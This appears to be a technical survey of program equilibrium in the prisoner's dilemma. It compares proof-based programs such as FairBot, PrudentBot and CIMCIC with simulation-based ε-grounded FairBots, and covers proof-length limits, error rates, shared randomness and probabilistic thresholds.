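FairBot cooperates only after proving in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that PA is sound (proves only true statements) about the programs' moves.

This limits what a player can earn against FairBot. A program that defects gets 1, because FairBot defects too, and a program that cooperates gets at most 3. If a program cooperates with some probability q below 1, FairBot can't prove that it will cooperate and so defects, which gives the program an expected payoff of 1 − q. No program therefore gets more than 3 against FairBot. A second FairBot gets exactly 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium with a surplus share of 1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses Löb's theorem to establish cooperation and a separate check of possible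 deviations to establish stability.

FairBot cooperates with more programs than CliqueBot, which defects against any program that isn't a copy of itself. If one of two FairBot players submits CooperateBot instead, the programs still cooperate and both players get 3.

This tolerance has a drawback. CooperateBot does as well as FairBot against FairBot, so a player can submit the simpler program without losing anything. But FairBot and CooperateBot are not an equilibrium, because the player with FairBot could switch to DefectBot and get 4.

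### PrudentBot

PrudentBot is designed to take the extra point from CooperateBot without losing FairBot's cooperation. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 4 points.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs some check of this kind, involving a third program, to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose program X decides only by what it can prove about how its opponent behaves towards X, and that X provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with X. CooperateBot does too, so X can't tell the two apart and has to cooperate with both.

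PrudentBot also needs an axiom that FairBot doesn't, which states that PA is consistent. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. A proof that FairBot defects therefore has to rule out that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

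PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent (PA+1), for the check involving DefectBot. If it used only PA for this check, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy, and both players would get 1.

PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that such a proof exists. PrudentBot then only has to prove that FairBot cooperates with it, while FairBot has to prove the same about PrudentBot. This is the same circularity as before, and by Löb's theorem they again cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

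PrudentBot's gain reduces total welfare. Against CooperateBot, FairBot produces 3 points for each player, while PrudentBot produces 4 for its owner and 0 for the other, so the surplus share falls from 1 to one half. Suppose 20% of opponents are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots. A player using PrudentBot expects 3.2 points per game instead of 3 with FairBot, but the average surplus share in those games falls from 1 to 0.9.

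Barasz and colleagues defend this behaviour with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and make its host seriously ill, with a small chance of starting a major outbreak. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus acts as a CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

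The example is persuasive because most people don't care about the virus's welfare, and Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that caring about it would change the payoffs. It supports PrudentBot as a good choice for its owner, but it doesn't show that exploiting CooperateBot is efficient when both players' payoffs count.

Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot could also have an indirect benefit. In a population where successful programs spread, PrudentBots might drive out CooperateBots. This would make it harder for DefectBots to survive, because they would have fewer programs to exploit.

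PrudentBot can be too strict, however. A comment on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, no program can exploit this variant. The variant also cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot. But proving that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore defects against the variant and both players get 1, whereas FairBot would have got 3.

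Using a stronger system for the DefectBot check solves this problem. Barasz and colleagues note that it lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. But they also describe a series of increasingly slow FairBots for which no fixed amount of strengthening is enough. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with any program past some point in the series.

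### CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues define another program, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which needs to prove less than FairBot does. It cooperates if it can prove "if CIMCIC cooperates, then the opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.

A proof that the opponent cooperates also proves that the opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does, so CIMCIC cooperates with every program that provably cooperates with it. It is also as safe as FairBot. CIMCIC cooperates only when it has proved this conditional, and by cooperating it meets the condition, so in a sound system the opponent cooperates too.

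The safeguard works against DefectBot, which never cooperates. The statement "if CIMCIC cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates" is true only because CIMCIC defects. CIMCIC can't find a proof of it, because finding one would make CIMCIC cooperate, and the statement would then be false.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that its cooperation guarantees the other's. If they are exact copies, both halves of this conditional are the same statement, so it has the form "if P, then P" and is trivially provable. If their code differs, the argument needs Löb's theorem. A proof that both cooperate would also prove both conditionals, which would make both programs cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists.

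Critch and colleagues show by a similar argument that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate with each other, and Oesterheld shows the same for CIMCIC and PrudentBot. Each of the three designs demands a different proof, but players don't have to choose the same design to cooperate. Oesterheld also gives PrudentBot a probability threshold so that it can cooperate with some programs that randomise.

### Who cooperates with whom

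The table gives the payoffs for all pairs of the six programs, assuming the proof systems are sound and the programs can search for proofs of any length.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CIMCIC | CliqueBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
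| **CliqueBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every pair chosen from FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC is a program equilibrium with a surplus share of 1, because no program can get more than 3 against any of them. CliqueBot gets none of the surplus with these programs. It defects against them because their texts differ from its own, and they defect because they can't prove that it cooperates.

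Among these six programs, PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot, and it does better against CooperateBot. A player who switches to CooperateBot still gets 3 against FairBot but only 0 against PrudentBot.

### Programs with a limit on proof length

A computer can't run FairBot as defined so far, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether PA proves it. FairBot could search forever without learning that no proof exists. Critch solves this by having the program check only proofs of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. The program always finishes, because there are finitely many texts within the limit.

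The limit on proof length matters even against trivial opponents. Critch and colleagues point out that a proof that DefectBot defects won't fit into ten characters, but in any reasonable system it will fit into a billion, which they estimate at about 200,000 pages.

Löb's original theorem is not enough when FairBot's proofs have a length limit, because it guarantees a proof of cooperation but not one of at most k characters. Critch proved a version that accounts for length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

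For the FairBots, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate, and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The theorem therefore applies, and the FairBots cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system must also prove that the proof exists. Critch estimates that in practical systems the length increases roughly in proportion to the original proof's length. If so, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which the FairBots' limit easily does.

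The logarithm comes from writing down the number k. A single general proof covers all large values of k, and a proof for one particular value only needs to insert the number, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. Doubling the limit therefore makes the proof only one digit longer. If, for illustration, everything except this number took 10,000 characters, the proof would fit within any limit from 10,014 upwards.

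"For all sufficiently large k" means that every limit above some threshold works. A programmer can't tell from this whether a particular limit, such as a million characters, is large enough. The threshold depends on the proof system and on how it encodes programs and proofs.

Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. Part of the task is checking whether a specific proof system meets a condition that Critch's theorem requires. Levine also suggests a small experiment that runs the search in a weak proof system and records the lowest limit at which two given programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since confirmed the FairBot result by computer for a fully specified system, but again only for sufficiently large k.

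Even a modest limit on proof length could require an impractical search, since 50 possible characters give about 10³⁴ texts of length 20. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a designer could have the program check the proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost immediately. The theorem also assumes that reasoning doesn't reduce the players' payoffs.

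It is less clear whether PrudentBot can work with a limit on its proofs. Barasz and colleagues expected all of their results to carry over to programs with such a limit, but Critch and colleagues consider this unproved and list a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues trace a closely related difficulty to an unsolved question about how long a proof of consistency has to be.

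### When longer proofs help and when they hurt

If the proof search limit k is too small for any relevant proof, two FairBots defect, each player gets 1, and the whole surplus is lost. Extending the search can raise the surplus share from 0 to 1. For a program that cooperates by default when it finds no proof, a longer search can lower the share from 1 to 0.

Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot because it gives the opponent the benefit of the doubt. The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. For CUPOD that move is defection, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of it exists for large k.

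| Programs, with the same limit k | Payoffs if k is too small for any proof | Payoffs if k is sufficiently large |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| FairBot, CooperateBot | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |
| CUPOD, CUPOD | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| CUPOD, DefectBot | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot, CUPOD | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

The last row was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD, and the statement FairBot tries to prove into the one CUPOD tries to prove, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which is impossible because FairBot can't be exploited. Both searches must therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the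 limit.

According to Critch and colleagues, two institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well may end up in conflict once they open their rules and records to each other. Such institutions should therefore consider adopting FairBot-like policies before they do so.

### Full cooperation or none

The two players don't have to choose the same limit or the same program. Critch proves a more general result for programs that cooperate whenever they find a sufficiently short proof that the opponent does. Each program adds to its limit an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's text. Without this allowance, a player could set a limit so large that the other program would use up its search just writing the number down. With a large enough allowance, any two such programs cooperate once both limits are above some threshold, which may differ from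 pair to pair.

If one program's limit is too small, both programs defect, however long the other can search. Suppose player 1's FairBot can search proofs of up to a billion characters and player 2's only proofs of up to ten. Player 2's program finds no proof and defects. Player 1's program therefore can't prove that player 2's cooperates, so it defects too, and each player gets 1.

Two FairBots either both cooperate or both defect, whatever their limits. If either program cooperates, it has found a proof that the other does, and in a sound system that proof is correct. The surplus share is therefore either 1 or 0, and the expected share is 0.9 for a designer who is 90% confident that the limits are high enough.

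The same is true of any two programs that never randomise and never cooperate with a defector. The surplus share can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if at least one program randomises or is open to exploitation, as CooperateBot is.

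## What do programs that simulate each other achieve, and what do errors cost them?

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be unable to find such a proof if its opponent is a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. But a player who can't prove anything about a program can still run it and see what it does.

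The obvious way to use the opponent's code is to submit a program that runs it and makes the same move. This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. If one player openly submitted it first, the other would have a good reason to submit a program that cooperates. But two copies of it playing each other never produce a move, because player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's again, and so on forever.

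### How a small chance of cooperation ends the regress

Oesterheld solved this problem in 2018 with the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability that the programmer chooses. The program has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes it in a few lines of Python.

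Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, and each run begins by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Player 1's program draws 0.62, which is above 0.1, so it runs player 2's program. That run draws 0.35 and runs player 1's program again. This run draws 0.04, which is below 0.1, so it cooperates. The simulated run of player 2's program copies this move, and player 1's original program does the same, so player 1 cooperates after two nested simulations. The computer works out player 2's move in a separate run with new random numbers, so that run may stop at a different depth.

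Each run has probability ε of starting no further simulation, so the probability of exactly n nested simulations is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. The average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01. Long chains are rare, and with ε = 0.1, fewer than one in 200 has more than 50 simulations.

It may seem odd that two such programs cooperate with certainty when ε is small. But ε is only the chance that a run stops at a given point. The run stops eventually, and it can only stop by cooperating. All the runs above then copy that move. In symbols, if c is the probability that each program cooperates, then

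c = ε + (1 − ε)c,

and the only solution is c = 1 as long as ε is above 0. If ε is 0, the equation becomes c = c, which any value satisfies, because plain copying never settles on a move.

Oesterheld's 2022 note confirms that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε. If player 1 uses ε = 0 and player 2 uses ε = 0.1, both still cooperate, but player 1's program needs 19 nested simulations on average, instead of 9 when both use ε = 0.1.

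Filan (2026) suggested in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that this back-and-forth is wasteful, since the time FairBot needs for its proof doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Oesterheld largely agreed, but proposed a shortcut. A compiler could recognise that the two programs will only call each other until one of them stops, and draw the depth at random without running anything. This requires some analysis of the opponent's text, but if the compiler failed to recognise the opponent, the programs would still cooperate and would only run more slowly.

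### When cooperating is the best reply

Suppose player 2 submits an ε-grounded FairBot, and player 1 submits some program that cooperates with it with probability q. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. A player's expected payoff is 1, minus their own probability of cooperating, plus three times the other's, so player 1 expects

1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

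Against an ε-grounded FairBot, a program that always defects gets 1 + 3ε, and one that always cooperates gets 3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if ε is at most 2/3. Below this limit, more cooperation always gives player 1 a higher payoff, so no program gets more than 3. Two ε-grounded FairBots are then a program equilibrium with a surplus share of 1. Oesterheld states the same limit for these payoffs.

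The argument also applies to other programs that respond to how often the opponent cooperates. Suppose that whenever player 1's cooperation probability rises by x, player 2's rises by s times x. For the ε-grounded FairBot, s is 1 − ε. Player 1 loses x by cooperating more and gains 3sx from player 2's response, so cooperating more raises its payoff when 3s > 1. A program therefore needs to match only slightly more than a third of any change in the opponent's cooperation probability to make cooperation worthwhile.

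A generous program can fail this condition. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a version of NicerBot that cooperates with a probability ε higher than the probability it expects of its opponent, and notes that this program is not a best response to itself. With ε = 0.1, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time. Cooperating more often than that brings the opponent no further reward, so s is 0 in this range. The opponent gets 1 + 3 − 0.9 = 3.1 by defecting one time in ten, more than the 3 from full cooperation. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem because it defects more often whenever its opponent does.

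### Other opponents

Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a defector. Against DefectBot, its expected payoff is 1 − ε, and DefectBot's is 1 + 3ε. The table gives the ε-grounded FairBot's results for ε = 0.1.

| Opponent | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot or CIMCIC | 3 | 3 | 1 |
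| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| DefectBot or CliqueBot | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

With ε = 0.01, the loss against DefectBot is only a hundredth of a point. If programs ran without errors and computing time didn't matter, a tiny ε would have no drawback.

Oesterheld proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot and CIMCIC, even though these rely on proofs instead of simulations. CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. This proof is very short, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies CIMCIC's cooperation. FairBot has to prove outright that its opponent cooperates, which again requires Löb's theorem. A strict PrudentBot does not cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with certainty.

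The program cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gives up the extra point it could get by defecting. In the Filan interview, Oesterheld argued that this may be sensible against a strategic opponent. Such an opponent could choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs that each check behaviour towards the one before. Suppose the opponent uses each of the first two programs half the time. A player whose program defects against CooperateBot gets 4 from CooperateBot but at most 1 from the second program, for an average of at most 2.5. A player whose program cooperates with both gets 3.

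Oesterheld accepted that real tournaments also contain many badly written programs, and that a program gains by exploiting them. But a simulating program can't easily identify them, because it would need to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. Running the opponent against the actual program doesn't show this. In any case, cooperating with CooperateBot is efficient for the two players together.

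### What errors cost

Both programs cooperate with certainty only if every simulation reports the right move. Suppose instead that every run, including the simulated ones, flips its move with probability η. A run then intends to cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, where c is the probability that the run it simulates ends in cooperation. The flip turns an intended probability m into η + (1 − 2η)m, so

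c = η + (1 − 2η)[ε + (1 − ε)c].

Solving for c gives

c = [η + (1 − 2η)ε] / [1 − (1 − 2η)(1 − ε)].

The shortfall from full cooperation has a simpler form:

1 − c = η / (ε + 2η − 2ηε).

Both players cooperate with the same probability, so c is also the surplus share. The table shows the results when one run in a hundred goes wrong (η = 0.01).

| ε | Average number of nested simulations | Surplus share | Each player's payoff |
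|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.66 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.52 | 2.05 |

A smaller ε leads to more errors because it lengthens the chain of runs, and each run can go wrong. The chain has 1/ε runs on average, including the original one, and every run above an error copies the wrong move until another error reverses it. When the error rate η is much smaller than ε, the shortfall is therefore roughly η/ε. With ε = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the programs lose more than 8% of the surplus. If ε is far below the error rate, the chain usually contains many errors, and the final move is close to a coin toss.

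Errors also occur separately in the two players' chains of simulations. With ε = 0.1, both players cooperate 84% of the time, exactly one defects 16% of the time, and both almost never defect. Most of the loss therefore comes from games in which one player cooperates and the other defects because its program simulated a defection that never happened.

The damage depends on where errors occur and which moves they change. If only the real moves can go wrong, the simulations always end in cooperation and the surplus share is 0.99 for any ε. If errors happen in every run but only turn cooperation into defection, a later error cannot turn a defection back into cooperation. The surplus share then falls to 0.50 at ε = 0.01 and to 0.09 at ε = 0.001.

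A time limit has a similar effect. Filan describes a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. Suppose a computer allows 100 nested simulations and treats any longer run as a defection. With ε = 0.01, each player then cooperates only 64% of the time, even if nothing else goes wrong. With ε = 0.1, the players almost never reach the limit.

### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments (Akin 2013, *The Prisoners Dilemma*). Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot goes through the same steps within a single game. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each run above it to the next round.

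The ε-grounded FairBot also loses as much to DefectBot as tit-for-tat loses per round to a constant defector. In a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, tit-for-tat loses one point in the first round and nothing afterwards. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the loss is ε per round.

Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates in turn, and they alternate defecting until one of them makes another mistake. With a 1% error rate and a 10% chance that each round is the last, the two cooperate in 92% of rounds on average, the same rate as the programs with ε = 0.1. In a very long game, their cooperation rate approaches one half.

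One remedy is to forgive some defections. Wikipedia's *Tit for tat* describes a variant that occasionally cooperates after a defection to escape the "death spiral". According to Frozen Evolution's *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, a generous version of tit-for-tat can beat the original when players make errors.

The ε-grounded FairBot can also forgive, by cooperating with probability g after simulating a defection. It then intends to defect only if it doesn't stop at once, the simulated opponent defects, and it doesn't forgive, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − g)(1 − c). A program with no forgiveness and a larger ε, equal to 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − g), would cooperate and defect with the same probabilities. Forgiving 30% of defections with ε = 0.01 is therefore equivalent to setting ε to about 0.31. At an error rate of 1%, either change raises the surplus share from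 0.66 to 0.97, but the larger ε requires about two nested simulations instead of 99.

More forgiveness raises the loss to DefectBot from 0.01 to about 0.31 points, so the best ε depends on which opponents the program is likely to meet. Suppose that all players who use the program choose the same ε, errors occur in 1% of runs, and the remaining players submit DefectBot. The program's users then get the highest average payoff with an ε of about 0.12 if half of all opponents are DefectBots, and about 0.41 if a tenth are. Both values are much larger than the tiny ε that would be best without errors.

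Errors also affect stability. With ε = 0.01 and a 1% error rate, each player expects 2.33 but could expect 2.95 by switching to CooperateBot, which would also raise the other player's payoff to 2.99. The original pair is therefore not an equilibrium. CooperateBot doesn't simulate anything, so switching to it ends the chain of simulations before many errors can accumulate and leads to more cooperation. The new pair isn't stable either, because the other player could then switch to DefectBot and get 3.96.

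With an error rate of η, s is (1 − 2η)(1 − ε), and whenever 3s > 1, the best reply to an ε-grounded FairBot is to cooperate as often as possible. Another ε-grounded FairBot doesn't do this, because it copies simulated mistakes. Two of them are an exact equilibrium only if 3s = 1, when every program, including DefectBot, does equally well against them. At an error rate of 1%, this requires an ε of about 0.66 and gives a surplus share of 0.985.

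### Simulating more than one run

The original program reacts to a single simulated move, so it can't use strategies that depend on a longer history or on several opponents. Simply adding more simulations doesn't work, because they may never all finish. Cooper and colleagues consider a program that cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise starts two simulations. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below one half, this is more than one, so the runs multiply faster than they stop, and the probability that they all finish is at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, this upper bound is one in nine.

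Some games with more players need only one simulation. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma from the same work, each program copies a randomly chosen opponent, and full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. But this approach fails if a program has to punish one particular player, because the simulated player may have defected only in response to another player.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by controlling the random numbers that the simulations use. Each program receives a long list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. For example, with ε = 0.1 and a list that starts with 0.62, 0.35, 0.81 and 0.04, the count is three. The program treats itself as being in round four of an imaginary repeated game. To reconstruct the earlier rounds, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened versions of the list:

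- with the first three numbers removed, the list starts with 0.04, which gives the moves in round one
- with the first two removed, it starts with 0.81, which gives round two
- with only the first removed, it starts with 0.35, which gives round three.

Every simulation stops at the same number, 0.04, so the process is certain to finish. The program can now respond to the whole history, for example by defecting forever after a single defection.

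The number of runs could still be very large, because each simulated program reconstructs the earlier rounds again. With two players, a count of three leads to 26 nested runs, and a count of 20 leads to about 3.5 billion. Most of these are duplicates, so if the computer stores and reuses the result of each run, it needs only 6 and 40 runs respectively. Cooper and colleagues prove that without storage, the average running time is infinite when at least two of the programs use an ε below one half. With storage, it is finite and grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, provided that the strategy is quick to compute.

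### Which payoffs simulation can reach

The payoffs that simulating programs can reach depend on whether the programs receive the same list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where they do. With any number of players, the programs can reach every combination of payoffs that is feasible with correlation and gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

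If each program has only its own private list, the theorem fails in general but holds for games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each player's move. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 is such a game, since cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Simulation can therefore reach every point of the kite that gives both players more than 1, without exact copies, proofs or shared coin flips.

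For example, suppose player 1 is supposed to always cooperate and player 2 to cooperate half the time, with payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. Player 2's program can cooperate in every other round of the imaginary game, and both programs can defect after any deviation. If player 1 instead defects with some probability, the probability that player 2's program detects this is about 1 − ε times the probability of defection. Player 1 gains 1 point per defection and loses about 1.5 points per detection, so deviating doesn't benefit player 1 when ε is small.

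Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this one allows many bad outcomes, and the players still have to agree on which outcome to aim for. Oesterheld told Filan that he has very mixed feelings about such results, which game theorists often treat as good news.

### What shared randomness changes

A game about three pirates shows why private random numbers are not always enough. The pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everybody gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. If more than one pirate defects and fewer than two hire lawyers, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each. Pirate 1 therefore gets 14 by defecting unless both others hire lawyers.

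Programs that share random numbers can get 10 gold pieces each, because the other two programs simulate the same history and detect a defection together. Cooper and colleagues show how pirate 1 can gain by defecting when the numbers are private. Pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect a defection with probability 3/4, but independently, so they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 expects 10.75 gold pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, they hurt pirate 1 only in games where it cooperates, and it still expects about 10.66.

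More elaborate simulations can't solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only through simulation can't sustain 10 each without shared randomness, under mild conditions on when the programs halt. Tennenholtz's programs can, because they compare texts, and both punishers detect at once that the third text is wrong.

Copying can also be too weak a response in two-player games. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. If player 2 is fair, the payoffs are $4 and $2. By being greedy, player 2 gains $4 if player 1 still sends the money, but loses the $2 if player 1 keeps the $3. To deter small amounts of greed, player 1's probability of sending has to fall at least twice as fast as player 2's probability of being fair. In the prisoner's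 dilemma, a player's probability of cooperating only has to fall a third as fast as the other player's.

A program that copies one simulated move responds less strongly to greed than one that requires two fair simulations. If player 2 is greedy a quarter of the time, a program that copies one move sends the money three quarters of the time, and player 2 expects $2.25. Cooper and colleagues have player 1's program run player 2's twice, with independent random numbers, and send the money only if both runs are fair. Player 2 then expects only $1.69 from the same amount of greed. Player 2's program returns the $4 without simulating anything, so the two runs don't cause an endless regress. It remains an open question how far such methods extend in two-player games without shared randomness.

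Players may not need an outside source of shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string of bits into their program. The programs would combine the strings to generate the list, much as Kalai and colleagues' devices combine two random numbers. But a finite string can generate only finitely many different lists, so the imaginary game has a last possible round. A program that recognised this round could defect safely, because no other program would be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues expect longer strings to make this hard to exploit in practice, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the strings grow.

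## What happens when a program accepts proof of probable cooperation?

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent is certain to cooperate. It therefore defects against a program that cooperates with it 99% of the time. A designer could relax this requirement by having the program look for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least θ. The program's tolerance is 1 − θ, so a threshold of 0.95 gives a tolerance of 0.05.

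The proof itself remains exact. Levine points out that FairBot makes a binary distinction, because it either finds the required proof within its limit or doesn't. A program with a threshold makes the same distinction, but it looks for a proof that its opponent is likely enough to cooperate. Such a proof establishes the odds, so only the outcome of the opponent's random choice remains uncertain, unlike when someone is fairly confident about an opponent that nobody has analysed.

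A small tolerance can leave full cooperation intact, lower the surplus share by about as much as the tolerance, or eliminate cooperation, depending on where in the design it is used. The figures for thresholds on cooperation and for safety margins are worked calculations for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, not published results.

### Proofs about coin flips

Peano arithmetic (PA) describes whole numbers and has no built-in notion of chance. In an appendix to the 2022 note, Oesterheld therefore treats randomness as an input. Each program receives an endless random string of 0s and 1s along with the opponent's code and processes both deterministically, so probabilities can be proved by counting.

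For example, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 1/8 can cooperate if its first three random bits are all 0, and otherwise run the opponent and copy its move. The three bits have eight equally likely values, so a proof in PA that this program defects against DefectBot with probability at least 3/4 has to show that at least six of them lead to defection. Seven do, because the program runs DefectBot and copies its defection for every value except 000.

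Other claims are harder to prove. For example, two ε-grounded FairBots finish running each other with probability 1, but no fixed number of bits is enough to establish this. Oesterheld's results don't need such claims, because their proofs only have to distinguish strings that start with the required zeros from strings that don't.

Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) allows more complicated conditions. Its randomising agents choose between finitely many probability distributions over moves, depending on what they can prove about the opponent's probabilities. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, an agent can look for a proof of any polynomial inequality in q, such as q ≥ 9/10 or q² ≥ 1/2.

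All the probabilities must be algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and include all fractions. PA can decide every polynomial inequality between such numbers, so it is still possible to calculate what two agents will do. That calculation might not be possible with a much wider class of probabilities or conditions. The restriction doesn't limit what the players can achieve as long as the payoffs are algebraic too.

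### Why Löb's theorem still applies

Löb's theorem covers every statement that PA can express, including statements about probabilities. Oesterheld uses it to show that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate:

1. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. This is how FairBot works.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, whatever its random bits are. It either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation.
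3. PA can verify both steps, so it proves "if it is provable that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates.

FairBot finds this proof, and both programs cooperate with certainty. The coin flip doesn't prevent this, because both results lead to the same move.

Löb's theorem also applies to a threshold FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least θ, and otherwise defects. Suppose both players submit one with θ = 0.95, and let P be the statement that both programs cooperate with probability at least 0.95. A proof of P would make both programs cooperate with certainty, which would make P true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, so both programs cooperate with certainty even though they only look for a proof of at least 95% cooperation.

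Their thresholds don't have to match. If one program uses 0.9 and the other 0.95, the same proof satisfies both.

### PrudentBot with too strict a threshold

A strict PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot because that FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

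With ε = 0.1, the ε-grounded FairBot passes if θ is at most 0.9. PrudentBot then only has to prove that the opponent cooperates with it, as FairBot does, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

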